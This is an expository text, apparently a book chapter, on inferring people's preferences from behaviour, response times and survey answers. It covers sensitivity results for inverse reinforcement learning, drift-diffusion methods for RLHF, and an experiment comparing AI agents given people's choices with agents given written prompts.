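Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. Both measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the real probability of each action with the model's:

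divergence = the average of ln(real probability ÷ model's probability), over the actions the person really takes

The divergence is zero when the model is exactly right. If a worker orders A 80 percent of the time and the model predicts 70 percent, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) = 0.026.

The discouraging theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any observed actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but whose real reward function is very far from the inferred one. In the proof, this person behaves as the model predicts, except that they strongly favour actions in tiny intervals around the observed ones.

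Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely, because the person's quirk has to fall exactly where the observer happened to look. The intervals are also so narrow that such a person would seldom choose an action inside them, so the data would be atypical even for them.

The encouraging theorem gives a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

It requires both the person's behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in the reward. As one part of the reward function increases, such as the value of chocolate, the logarithm of the probability of a particular choice may rise and then fall, but it must never rise again. Its curve must also bend downwards everywhere by at least a constant c. For example, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable should never lead them back to vanilla.

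Suppose A is worth 0.85 more than B to the worker. A Boltzmann rule with beta at 1 predicts that they will order A 70 percent of the time, but they actually order it 80 percent of the time. The observer therefore infers a difference of 1.39, and the squared error is 0.54² = 0.29. For this rule, c can be 0.1 as long as every choice share lies between about 11 and 89 percent. The theorem then limits the squared error to (2 ÷ 0.1) × 0.026 = 0.52, and the actual error is within that limit. If the shares could reach 99 percent, c would fall to about 0.01 and the limit would rise to about 5. That limit is too loose to be useful, because a person who almost never makes mistakes provides little evidence of how strong their preferences are.

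Log-concavity fails when the same action suits people at both extremes. Suppose a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one leave from the same station, and driving falls between them in speed and price. People who care very little or a great deal about time walk to the station, and everyone else drives. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell which of the two groups the walker belongs to. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid, where going up is the best move when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

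They also tested the theorem's prediction with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Many crashed before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then inferred the pad's position from the program's behaviour using a series of increasingly accurate models. The inferred position became more accurate as the models did. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and human preferences usually have many more parts.

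### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs about the world

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two rank all possible ways of behaving, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. Any error, however small, in the assumed discount factor or in the assumptions about where actions lead can produce a reward function at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

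The example of the commuter and the cafe shows why. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.9 can't distinguish the true reward function from the one that adds 900 for entering the cafe and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. If the commuter's real γ is 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 910 and no longer cancels the 900 reward. The second reward function then makes the cafe route worse by 10, which might outweigh everything the commuter cares about. A larger potential would make the error larger.

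Small changes in behaviour can also lead an observer to infer very different reward functions. If one worker orders A 50.1 percent of the time and another 49.9 percent, a Boltzmann observer will infer opposite rankings from almost identical behaviour. The distance measure counts this as the largest possible error because it ignores how strong a preference is. The mistake does the workers very little harm if they are almost indifferent, but it could do them great harm if they care a lot and choose carelessly.

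Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for not establishing when log-concavity holds. They also object to squared error, since two reward functions can be far apart by this measure and still rank everything identically. Their own results, though, describe the worst case, so a single pair of misleading reward functions rules out a guarantee, even if such pairs are rare.

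This explains most of the disagreement. An observer can infer the bonus at the cafe only by allowing a separate reward for every step, rather than assuming that reward depends only on minutes and hills. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function then has to satisfy the restriction.

If a person discounts exponentially and the Boltzmann model is right, unlimited data would reveal how they rank every way of behaving. If they discount hyperbolically, even the right model and unlimited data may not reveal that ranking. The table compares the rewards in Skalse and Abate's example of the naive planner at the gym with another set of rewards, using k = 1.

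| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, as judged at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan, as judged at the start | Join and exercise | Join and stay at home |

The naive planner compares the values in the fourth and fifth rows with zero, the value of going home. These values are the same for both people, so the two people behave identically at every level of noise. An assistant watching them could not tell which one would welcome a reminder to exercise.

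### Good predictions from the wrong preference

Observers often check a model by testing its predictions on new data. This can expose a bad model, but it can't show that a model has the right preference. The smoker who wants to quit is a simple case. Suppose they smoke on 95 percent of days, so the log-odds of smoking are 2.94. Two models fit equally well:

- Smoking is worth 2.94 more to the person than not smoking, and they follow the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1.
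- Not smoking is worth 2 more to them, but whenever cigarettes are within reach, a craving adds 4.94 to the pull of smoking.

Both models predict a 95 percent chance of smoking tomorrow and on every later day like it, so no amount of data from such days will distinguish them. But an assistant relying on the first model would buy more cigarettes, while one relying on the second would hide them.

The two models also make different predictions about new situations. Suppose the person can throw the packet away in the evening, when they feel no craving, and the choice will hold for the next day. The first model gives a 5 percent chance that they will, and the second gives 88 percent, so throwing it away would be strong evidence against the first model. But treating the craving as part of the planner rather than part of what the person wants would still be a normative assumption. Somebody else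 could say that the person has one preference in the evening and another in the morning.

Shah and colleagues found that the model that best predicts behaviour can be almost the worst at inferring preferences. They tested how well each learned planner and reward function predicted a perfect planner's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. The network trained with neither kind of help predicted best, at 72 percent of the moves, while the one that started from a perfect planner predicted 64 percent. Yet following the first network's inferred rewards brought only 2.6 percent of the available reward, compared with 88.5 percent for the second.

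### A sensitivity check

Since the data can't single out a planner, an observer should try several and see which conclusions depend on the choice:

1. List the plausible planners before seeing which preferences they imply. The list should cover different kinds of error, such as noise, habit, limited reading and temptation. Leave out planners that seek the worst outcome, and say openly that this is an assumption.
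2. Fit each planner to the same data, and drop any that clearly fails to predict new choices. Don't pick a winner from the rest by small differences in accuracy.
3. For each remaining planner, vary the uncertain parts, especially the discount rate, the choice set and the person's beliefs. Keep every reward function that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method that does this for people who pay a cost for attention. It produces a set of possible preferences and attention costs instead of a single estimate.
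4. Compare the rankings of complete options, since the rewards for single steps can change without changing behaviour.
5. Keep the conclusions that hold under every remaining planner. Where planners disagree, look for a situation in which they predict different choices.

Suppose the office worker orders lunch on 100 hurried days and 100 unhurried ones, always from a menu that lists A, B and C in that order. On hurried days they order A 72 times, B 24 and C 4. On unhurried days they order A 30 times, B 60 and C 10.

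| Assumed planner | Fits both kinds of day? | Inferred ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule with the same values and beta every day | No | A, B, C |
| Takes the first meal on 60 percent of hurried days, otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule | Yes | B, A, C |
| Orders what they like when hurried and what sounds respectable when not | Yes | A, B, C |
| Reads one, two or three lines, then takes the best meal read | Yes | C, B, A |

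The first planner predicts the same shares on both kinds of day, so the observer can drop it. The other three fit perfectly, but no pair of meals has the same ranking under all three. Even the conclusion that the worker likes C least depends on assuming that they usually read as far as C.

The observer then moves C to the top of the menu on 50 unhurried days, and the worker orders it on five of them. The planner that reads only part of the menu predicted C every time, so the observer can drop that planner too. Both remaining planners rank A and B above C, so an assistant can now safely rule out C.

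The two planners still disagree about A and B. Listing C first on hurried days would help distinguish the planners, because the one with the habit predicts that the worker will order C 64 percent of the time and the other predicts 4 percent. Until somebody tries this, the assistant has no good reason to rank either A or B above the other.

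## Using response times to measure the strength of a preference

A record of choices can also include how long each choice took. Someone who likes one meal much more than another usually decides quickly, while someone who is almost indifferent tends to hesitate. Response time can therefore show how strong a preference is when the choice shows only its direction. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, customers of an online shop skip most of the products it recommends. They skip both products they slightly dislike and products they would never buy, but they tend to skip the latter faster.

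A deadline makes response times harder to interpret. If the office worker has two minutes to order lunch, every order takes less than two minutes, even when the worker likes the meals about equally. A quick order might mean that the worker has a strong preference, or it might mean that the worker was willing to choose with less thought. Distinguishing these explanations requires a model of how preference and caution together determine both the choice and its timing.

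### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person comparing A with B gathers evidence about which is better. The evidence starts at zero, and positive values favour A. It changes by an average of v per second, a rate called the drift, with random noise that has a variance of 1 per second. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +a and B if it reaches −a. The drift v represents how much more the person values A than B, and the threshold a represents how cautious the person is.

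The model gives a formula for the choice and another for the time:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When v is zero, the mean time is a².

The first formula is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options, with beta equal to 2a. A person who lowers the threshold decides faster and less consistently, as people did in several of the experiments on haste.

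The second formula follows from a short argument. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the mean choice is tanh(av). The evidence always finishes at a times the choice, so on average it finishes at a times the mean choice. It also changes by v per second, so its average finishing point must equal v times the mean decision time. Setting these equal gives

mean choice ÷ mean decision time = v ÷ a

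The formula needs average times because single times vary a lot. When a is 1, an indifferent person takes 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.82. A person with a v of 3 takes 0.33 seconds on average, so an indifferent person will sometimes choose that quickly too, and one choice made in a third of a second is only weak evidence of a strong preference.

### Separating haste from a weaker preference

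Suppose v is 1 with and without time pressure, but pressure lowers the person's threshold from 1 to 0.5.

| | No pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share choosing the better option | 88% | 73% |
| Mean decision time, in seconds | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Mean choice | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Half the log-odds (a × v) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean choice ÷ mean time (v ÷ a) | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the last two rows (v²) | 1 | 1 |

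An observer who looks only at the choices will think the preference has halved. An observer who looks only at mean choice divided by mean time will think it has doubled, because a lower threshold shortens the times more than it weakens the choices. Multiplying the two figures cancels the threshold:

v² = (mean choice ÷ mean decision time) × half the log-odds

The square root gives the strength of the preference, and the more frequent choice gives its direction. Li and colleagues credit this identity to Xiang Chiong and others, who used it to study mobile advertisements. Dividing half the log-odds by the ratio instead gives a², which is 1 without pressure and 0.25 with it, so the observer can check whether the threshold fell.

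With choices alone, an observer could infer only the product of beta and the difference in value. Response times let the observer estimate the two separately, but only if the noise in the evidence stays the same. If a distraction doubled the standard deviation of the noise, the formula would give half the true v. An observer can therefore use response times to tell a hasty person from one with a weaker preference, but not to tell a weaker preference from noisier evidence.

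The log-odds also become infinite if the person chooses A every time. The usual correction treats ten choices of A out of ten as 95 percent, so the estimate depends on the correction when preferences are strong and there are few data.

### Learning from choices and times together

If a person's threshold never changes, the observer can rank the options from the ratio v ÷ a alone, without the log-odds. Li and colleagues were the first to build this into a system that learns by choosing which pairs of options to show. They model an option's value as a weighted sum of its features. The system has to find a person's favourite among many options in a fixed amount of that person's time. For each pair, it divides the mean choice by the mean decision time, then fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

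Response times help most when preferences are strong. When a is 1 and v is 3, a person picks A 99.75 percent of the time, and it is hard to tell this preference from an even stronger one using choices alone. According to the theory, one answer with its response time then contains as much information about the strength of the preference as roughly 34 answers without times. When v is 1, it contains only as much as 1.8 answers without times, and when the person is indifferent, the times add no information.

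To test the system, Li and colleagues took real choices and times from three experiments on food, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then used the fitted models to simulate new answers and times. The system that used times found the favourite more reliably than the one that used only choices. It also did better than a version based on the formula for v², presumably in part because that version has to estimate log-odds from few answers. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the test can't show how much real people's times would help.

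In reinforcement learning from human feedback, most pairs of answers appear only once, so a company can't calculate a mean time for each pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get round this in three steps:

1. Fit a rough reward model to the choices alone.
2. Use it, or a separate model, to predict the mean decision time for each pair.
3. Fit the final reward model to the choices, correcting each one for the difference between its actual and predicted time.

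The predicted times will be wrong, and if the final model treated them as true, any error in them would pass directly into the rewards. The correction in the third step greatly reduces the effect of small errors.

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function. They simulated 2,000 comparisons at each of several thresholds, without giving the method the threshold. Adding response times to the choices cut the average squared error in the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at a threshold of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at 2.5. The reward lost by picking the worse option fell less, by about 15 and 18 percent respectively. This makes sense, since an observer can misjudge how much better an option is and still pick it. The researchers also tested the method on a large collection of computer-generated images, but an existing scoring program stood in for people's preferences,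 and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times.

### People who differ in speed or in taste

People work at different speeds, so five seconds may be quick for one rater and slow for another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the times within a group, such as all the comparisons by one rater. If that rater took twice as long over every comparison, the order would be the same. They train a reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, with larger gaps for the faster choices in each group. The method assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within each group, so it doesn't need the drift-diffusion formulas.

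In simulations with five groups that responded at different speeds, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match the accuracy of learning from choices alone. When the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, the method raised accuracy on new comparisons from 76.3 percent with choices alone to 77.7 percent. Ranking all five groups' times together lowered accuracy to 69.9 percent, which was worse than not using the times at all.

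People also disagree about which option is better. Suppose 75 percent of raters slightly prefer answer X, with a v of 0.5, and 25 percent strongly prefer answer Y, with a v of −3. If a is 1, X gets 55 percent of the choices, but the average v is −0.375, which favours Y. Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean response time doesn't help, because the result also favours X.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average v even if the raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. They code each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on its time. When the threshold a is 1, the weight is 3 for a choice made in 0.25 seconds, 1 for one made in 0.5 seconds and 0.16 for one made in a full second. They prove that the average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the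 average v, however much people's preferences vary. They estimate the threshold from how rare very quick choices are, since a high threshold makes them rare whatever the preference.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between sooner and later payments. The method did as well as a version that was given the threshold, while the error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking as the data grew.

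The guarantee holds only if everyone has the same threshold. If one rater has a threshold of 0.5 and a v of 1, a method that assumes a threshold of 1 will score that preference at about 3 on average. Hasty people would then have more influence on the result than careful ones. Adding up the strengths of different people's preferences is also a moral choice, which Echenique and colleagues defend on utilitarian grounds.

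### How the methods do with real response times

Most of the gains so far come from simulated times.

| Work | Main assumption | Source of the times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Each person's threshold stays fixed | Simulated from models fitted to real people | Finds the favourite more reliably |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Everyone shares one reward function | Simulated | Squared error 29 to 50 percent lower |
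| Kaufmann and colleagues | Faster means stronger within a group | Simulated | Same accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Faster means stronger within a group | Real, from 227 raters | Benchmark score of 47.2, against 52.6 for choices alone |
| Echenique and colleagues | Everyone shares one threshold | Simulated, plus an existing dataset on payment dates | Removes the bias in the average preference |

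Kaufmann and colleagues found the failure with real response times when they trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which raters compared answers written by AI systems. On a separate benchmark, the model that used response times scored 47.2, about the same as one that used random rankings in their place (47.7) and well below one that used choices alone (52.6). On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, the times seemed to help a little, but random rankings helped almost as much. Agreement between raters was a much better sign of preference strength, and a model that used it scored 55.6.

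The recorded times included the decision, rating the answers on several qualities, and justifying the preference. Longer texts also took longer, with a typical within-rater correlation of 0.47. The correlation between time and agreement was only about −0.05 overall and −0.08 within raters. This is good evidence against using ordinary annotation logs to measure the strength of a preference, but weaker evidence about carefully measured decision times.

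Real response times have helped predict choices in a simpler task. In an experiment by Clithero that Li and colleagues describe, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with the same reference snack ten times. A drift-diffusion model fitted to their choices and response times predicted choices between pairs of snacks better than the logit model did. Recognising a snack takes little time, and people gave only one answer per question, so they spent most of each response time deciding.

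### Reading time and distraction

The formulas require the decision time, but measured response times also include the time a person spends looking at the options and pressing a button. In the earlier example, suppose this adds 0.4 seconds to every choice. The formula for v² then gives a strength of 0.81 without pressure and 0.61 with it, although the true value is 1 in both conditions. The extra time is a larger share of the total when people hurry, so pressure falsely appears to weaken the preference.

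To see whether reading adds to response times, the observer can check whether times rise with the length of the text, even when the choice is easy. For short, similar items, the observer can estimate a constant delay for each person and subtract it. In the three food experiments, the estimates averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds. An error in this constant matters less if the aim is only to find the favourite. When Li and colleagues left the delay in the recorded times, their system did about as well as before.

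A constant can't account for reading time when the texts are long. The observer could let people read both answers before starting the clock, although they may start deciding while they read. Otherwise, it is safer to compare times only for the same person and texts of similar length. This removes the effect of length, but the remaining differences in time may not reflect the strength of a preference. When Kaufmann and colleagues made this comparison with MultiPref, the already weak correlation between time and agreement became weaker.

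Distraction mostly produces a few very long response times. Suppose a person makes 100 choices that would average 0.76 seconds, but one takes a minute because the phone rings. The estimated strength falls from 1 to 0.75. Capping that time at 5 seconds brings it back to 0.97. Sawarni and colleagues propose such a cap. For one of the food experiments, Li and colleagues instead dropped times below 0.2 seconds, which are too short for a real decision, and times more than five standard deviations above the mean.

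The observer should set these limits in advance, as with any rule for dropping choices, and check that changing them doesn't affect the estimate much. A cap won't identify someone whose mind wanders a little on every choice, but eye-tracking might. Eye-tracking can also show whether the person's attention kept returning to one option, which some versions of the model treat as a cause of faster drift towards that option.

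### Thresholds that fall as a deadline nears

People may need less and less evidence to choose as time runs out, but the simple model keeps the threshold fixed during each choice. It therefore predicts that quick and slow choices between the same two options will be equally consistent. If the threshold falls, slow choices will be less consistent. With v at 1, a person picks the better option 88 percent of the time when the threshold is 1, but only 62 percent of the time once it has fallen to 0.25.

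The observer can check for a falling threshold by sorting repeated choices between the same options by how long they took. Lower consistency among the slow choices suggests that the threshold falls, but it could also mean that the preference varies from day today, since the person would choose more slowly on days when it is weak. If the drop in consistency appears only when there is a deadline, a falling threshold is the more likely cause. But Fudenberg and others have shown that a person who weighs accuracy against the time spent deciding may lower the threshold even without a deadline.

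With enough data, the observer can correct for the fall. The log-odds among choices made at a given moment equal 2v times the threshold at that moment. So the observer can use a separate log-odds for each decision time:

v² = the average of (choice × half the log-odds at its decision time) ÷ mean decision time

If the threshold is constant, this reduces to the earlier formula. Choices that miss the deadline need separate treatment because they are the slowest, and leaving them out makes the mean response time too short.

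### Choices that start with a lean

A person may also begin with a lean towards one option, as Chen and Krajbich found in choices about sharing money. In the model, the evidence then starts above or below zero. A lean can make the formula for v² point to the wrong option.

Suppose the office worker prefers B, with a v of −0.5 per minute, but has a habit of ordering A, so the evidence always starts at +0.3 instead of zero. The worker's threshold is 0.5 with two minutes to order and 2 with twenty minutes.

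| | Two minutes | Twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders for A | 71% | 17% |
| Mean decision time | 10 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Estimate of v from the formula | 1.06 in favour of A | 0.40 in favour of B |
| True v | 0.5 in favour of B | 0.5 in favour of B |

When the worker is hurried, little evidence is needed to reach the threshold for A, so orders for A are frequent and fast. From these orders, the formula gives a high estimate of the strength of the preference for A. With more time, the threshold is much further away, so the worker's initial lean toward A has less effect.

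The observer can detect the lean from the response times even if they see only the hurried orders. Without a lean, the model predicts that orders for A and B will take equally long on average. Here the hurried orders for A average 7 seconds and those for B average 19. The observer can then fit a model that treats the starting point as one of the unknowns.

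## Asking people what they prefer

Response times can show that the office worker initially leans towards meal A, but a record of orders cannot show what the worker thinks of a meal the kitchen has never served. An observer can ask the worker about that meal, but answers can also be unreliable, so stated preferences need as much checking as revealed ones.

### What questions can reach

Asking people what they prefer is most clearly useful for options that nobody has offered yet. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, point out that health researchers can ask people to choose between services that do not exist, or that would be hard to provide even in a trial.

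Questions can also help an observer understand habits that people regret. Asking the smoker who wants to quit whether they would rather be a non-smoker gives some evidence of whether they smoke because they like it or because they crave it, without waiting for an unusual situation. The observer still has to decide whether the answer should count for more than the choice to smoke.

Third, people can give reasons that their behaviour doesn't show. The dinner guest who left the last apple could say whether they were being polite or just don't like apples. The office worker could say they chose A because it was at the top of the list, or because B might contain nuts.

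A question can also specify which ranking it is about. "Which do you feel like now?" is about a momentary preference, and "Which would you order if you knew that neither contained nuts?" is about an informed one. "Thinking about how you want to eat this year, which should an assistant order for you?" comes closer to a reflective one.

People may also want something done for them differently from how they do it themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu and colleagues (2017) found that people wanted an automated car to drive more cautiously than they did, so a car that copied their driving would have been too aggressive for them. People also preferred the style they believed was their own, although they tended to drive more aggressively than they thought. Somebody who told the car to "drive like me" would probably have meant the more cautious style they had in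 mind, not the way they actually drove.

### Answers with nothing at stake

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do when their answer has no consequences and what they do when their choice has them. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 health studies that compared predictions from hypothetical choices with real choices, and pooled the results of ten. The predictions identified 89 percent of the people who went on to use a service, but only 52 percent of those who did not.

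Suppose a clinic offers a vaccine to 1,000 people and half of them accept. If a survey correctly predicts 89 percent of acceptances and 52 percent of refusals, it would identify 445 of the 500 people who accept, but it would also count 240 of the 500 who refuse as accepting. The clinic would order 685 doses and use 500. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the 95 percent interval for the 52 percent figure runs from 32 to 72 percent. None of the 14 studies tested whether the trade-offs people made in the surveys, such as how much money they would give up for a shorter wait, matched the ones they make in real life.

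Most research on the bias concerns prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21 percent on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies that asked people to value something, reports that they overstated the value by a factor of two. The estimates may differ partly because the studies covered different goods, and people have more experience paying for coffee than for a cleaner lake.

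The evidence on gambles is more mixed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which people's attitudes to risk differed substantially when real money was involved. It warns that the questions used to set up an AI agent would probably carry no stakes, so the agent could start with the wrong attitude to risk. But Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid versions.

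*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) shows that stakes can alter the effect of whatever the researcher is testing even when they leave the average outcome unchanged. So an observer who wants to know how haste changes answers can't assume that it changes unpaid answers in the same way as paid ones.

The usual remedy is to warn people before they answer that hypothetical answers tend to be too high, a method known as cheap talk. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that the warning lowers stated values by about 20 percent on average and works better when the bias is large. This variation may help explain why individual studies disagree. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies that tested a warning and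 published its text. Three found that it worked, and four had mixed results. A flat 20 percent reduction could also overcorrect the answers of people who were not exaggerating.

### Looking good, poor self-knowledge and wording

People may give the answer that reflects well on them, especially when nothing is at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,195 people decided how to share money with someone else. Hypothetical answers clustered around an equal split more than answers about a real £1 did, and a smaller experiment with £5 found the same pattern. This could be because people wanted to seem fair, or because they picked the most obvious answer when they had no reason to think harder.

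Other wrong answers are sincere. The drivers who misjudged their own style had no reason to lie about it, and neither does a student who believes a paper will take two days. This makes it risky to ask people how they usually behave, and a record of their behaviour is often more accurate.

Wording matters most when people have no firm view. In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) asked three groups whether they would pay certain amounts for better health, starting each group at a different amount. The first amount shifted what people said they would pay. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports experiments with three products in which a price mentioned beforehand influenced hypothetical answers but not real purchases. In one experiment, people answering hypothetically were also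 less likely to say they had considered whether they needed the product. Real stakes may therefore reduce some wording effects by making people think about the purchase.

The form of the question also affects the answer. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that measured attitudes to risk vary systematically with the procedure used.

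People's answers can still be useful. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites several studies in which answers to carefully designed questions predicted real choices or gave estimates of preferences similar to those from real choices. The relevant comparison for an observer is between the same people's answers and choices.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, made that comparison with AI agents. They analysed data from 267 American adults, who first chose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. Each person then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least 60 seconds on the instruction screen and could look back at their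 choices.

Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5 to build two agents for each person. One saw only the person's 13 choices, and the other saw only the written prompt. Each agent then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new but similar pairs. People had reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus could come from a lottery that one of the agents picked.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
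|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is statistically clear but small. It looks larger beside the 65 percent that an agent achieved with no information, since choices added nine points to that and prompts added six. Two choices matched the prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested the theory. Almost everybody answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about the individual. A conventional economic model with a Boltzmann-type error, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 percent, so the advantage of choices doesn't depend on using an AI system.

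The results differed widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46 percent of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often departed from the standard theory. They might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, which should not change the preference according to the theory. For people who never departed from the theory, the two agents performed about equally well. Each additional departure reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices.

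Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts predicted better than the human ones and were much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239. This shows that a text can hold most of the useful information in 13 choices. The result is weaker evidence that people knew their preferences but failed to express them, because Claude wrote its prompts from the choices, so they largely restated those choices. The people may not have noticed the pattern in what they chose. The result also depended on which model wrote the prompts. GPT-5.4's prompts were only 71 percent accurate, no better than the human ones, although GPT-5.4 reached 74 percent when it used Claude's.

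People were poor judges of which method suited them. Each had to give an agent either their choices or their prompt. Of those for whom one agent was better, 56 percent picked it, which is not significantly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as good, but they were often wrong about which was better. A company that lets users decide whether to describe their tastes or share their history should not expect them to choose well. It could instead test both methods on a few held-back choices.

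This experiment measured how well agents matched people's later choices, which favours agents that learned from choice data. If someone makes the same mistake in both sets of lotteries, an agent that learned the mistake and repeats it scores higher than one that followed a wiser written instruction. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their answers and choices differ, for example because of impatience or a wish to look good.

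The people in the experiment also chose without a deadline, so the experiment supports using calm choices to predict other calm choices. It provides no evidence that hurried choices are a better guide to what somebody wants than a prompt is. In the earlier record of 200 lunches, the worker ordered A on 72 percent of hurried days and B on 60 percent of unhurried ones. An agent that learned from the hurried days and always ordered A would match 72 percent of later hurried orders, while an agent that followed the prompt "I prefer B" would match only 24 percent. On unhurried days, the first agent would match 30 percent of orders and the second 60 percent.

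### Choosing between whole lives

Some preferences are hard to study through behaviour. Economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) argues that such evidence isn't automatically better than asking people. People who take dangerous jobs may have unusual preferences, the jobs differ in other ways, and few people are good at judging small changes in the risk of death. People can also believe that life is priceless and still not wear a seat belt.

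Researchers asked Americans to read two short biographies of fictional people and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates covering work, family, friends and hobbies. The researchers randomly varied each character's income, age at death and year of death, along with sentences about hardship at work and good health. This variation lets them estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life without asking them to think about probabilities.

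To improve the quality of the data, the researchers also removed people who seemed to be using AI and people who had spent less than 30 seconds on any pair. The latter made up about one in six of those who completed the first survey. The remaining people typically took 2.2 minutes per pair. Four weeks later, many of them answered a second survey that repeated one of their earlier pairs. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population.

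Even unhurried answers to careful questions contained a lot of noise. When a pair was repeated, people gave the same answer 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person sometimes answers from a stable preference and otherwise picks at random. If 30 percent of answers are random, both answers come from the preference with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and those always agree. In the other 51 percent of cases, at least one answer is random, so the two agree half the time. The total rate of agreement is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5, or about 74 percent.

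The choices weren't only noise, however. Income, length of life and hardship at work all clearly affected them. The sentence about good health had no detectable effect, perhaps because one clause is easy to miss in a long story. Two people judging the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. After allowing for random answers, the researchers estimated that on average about 80 percent of people truly preferred one life in a pair and 20 percent preferred the other.

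They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. Its choices correlated with a person's choices at 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 between two people. When it answered without reasoning first, the values its choices implied for longer life and for avoiding hardship were within 50 percent of the human ones. But much of its advantage in prediction came from being less noisy and following the majority. Telling it about a respondent's family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results. A model like this could help a researcher who wants to know what most Americans prefer, but it can't replace asking the person an assistant will serve.

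The study did not compare people's answers with their actual behaviour. Its argument against relying on behaviour is reasonable, and its checks show that the answers follow a pattern, but not that the pattern matches what people would choose if they were really offered those lives.

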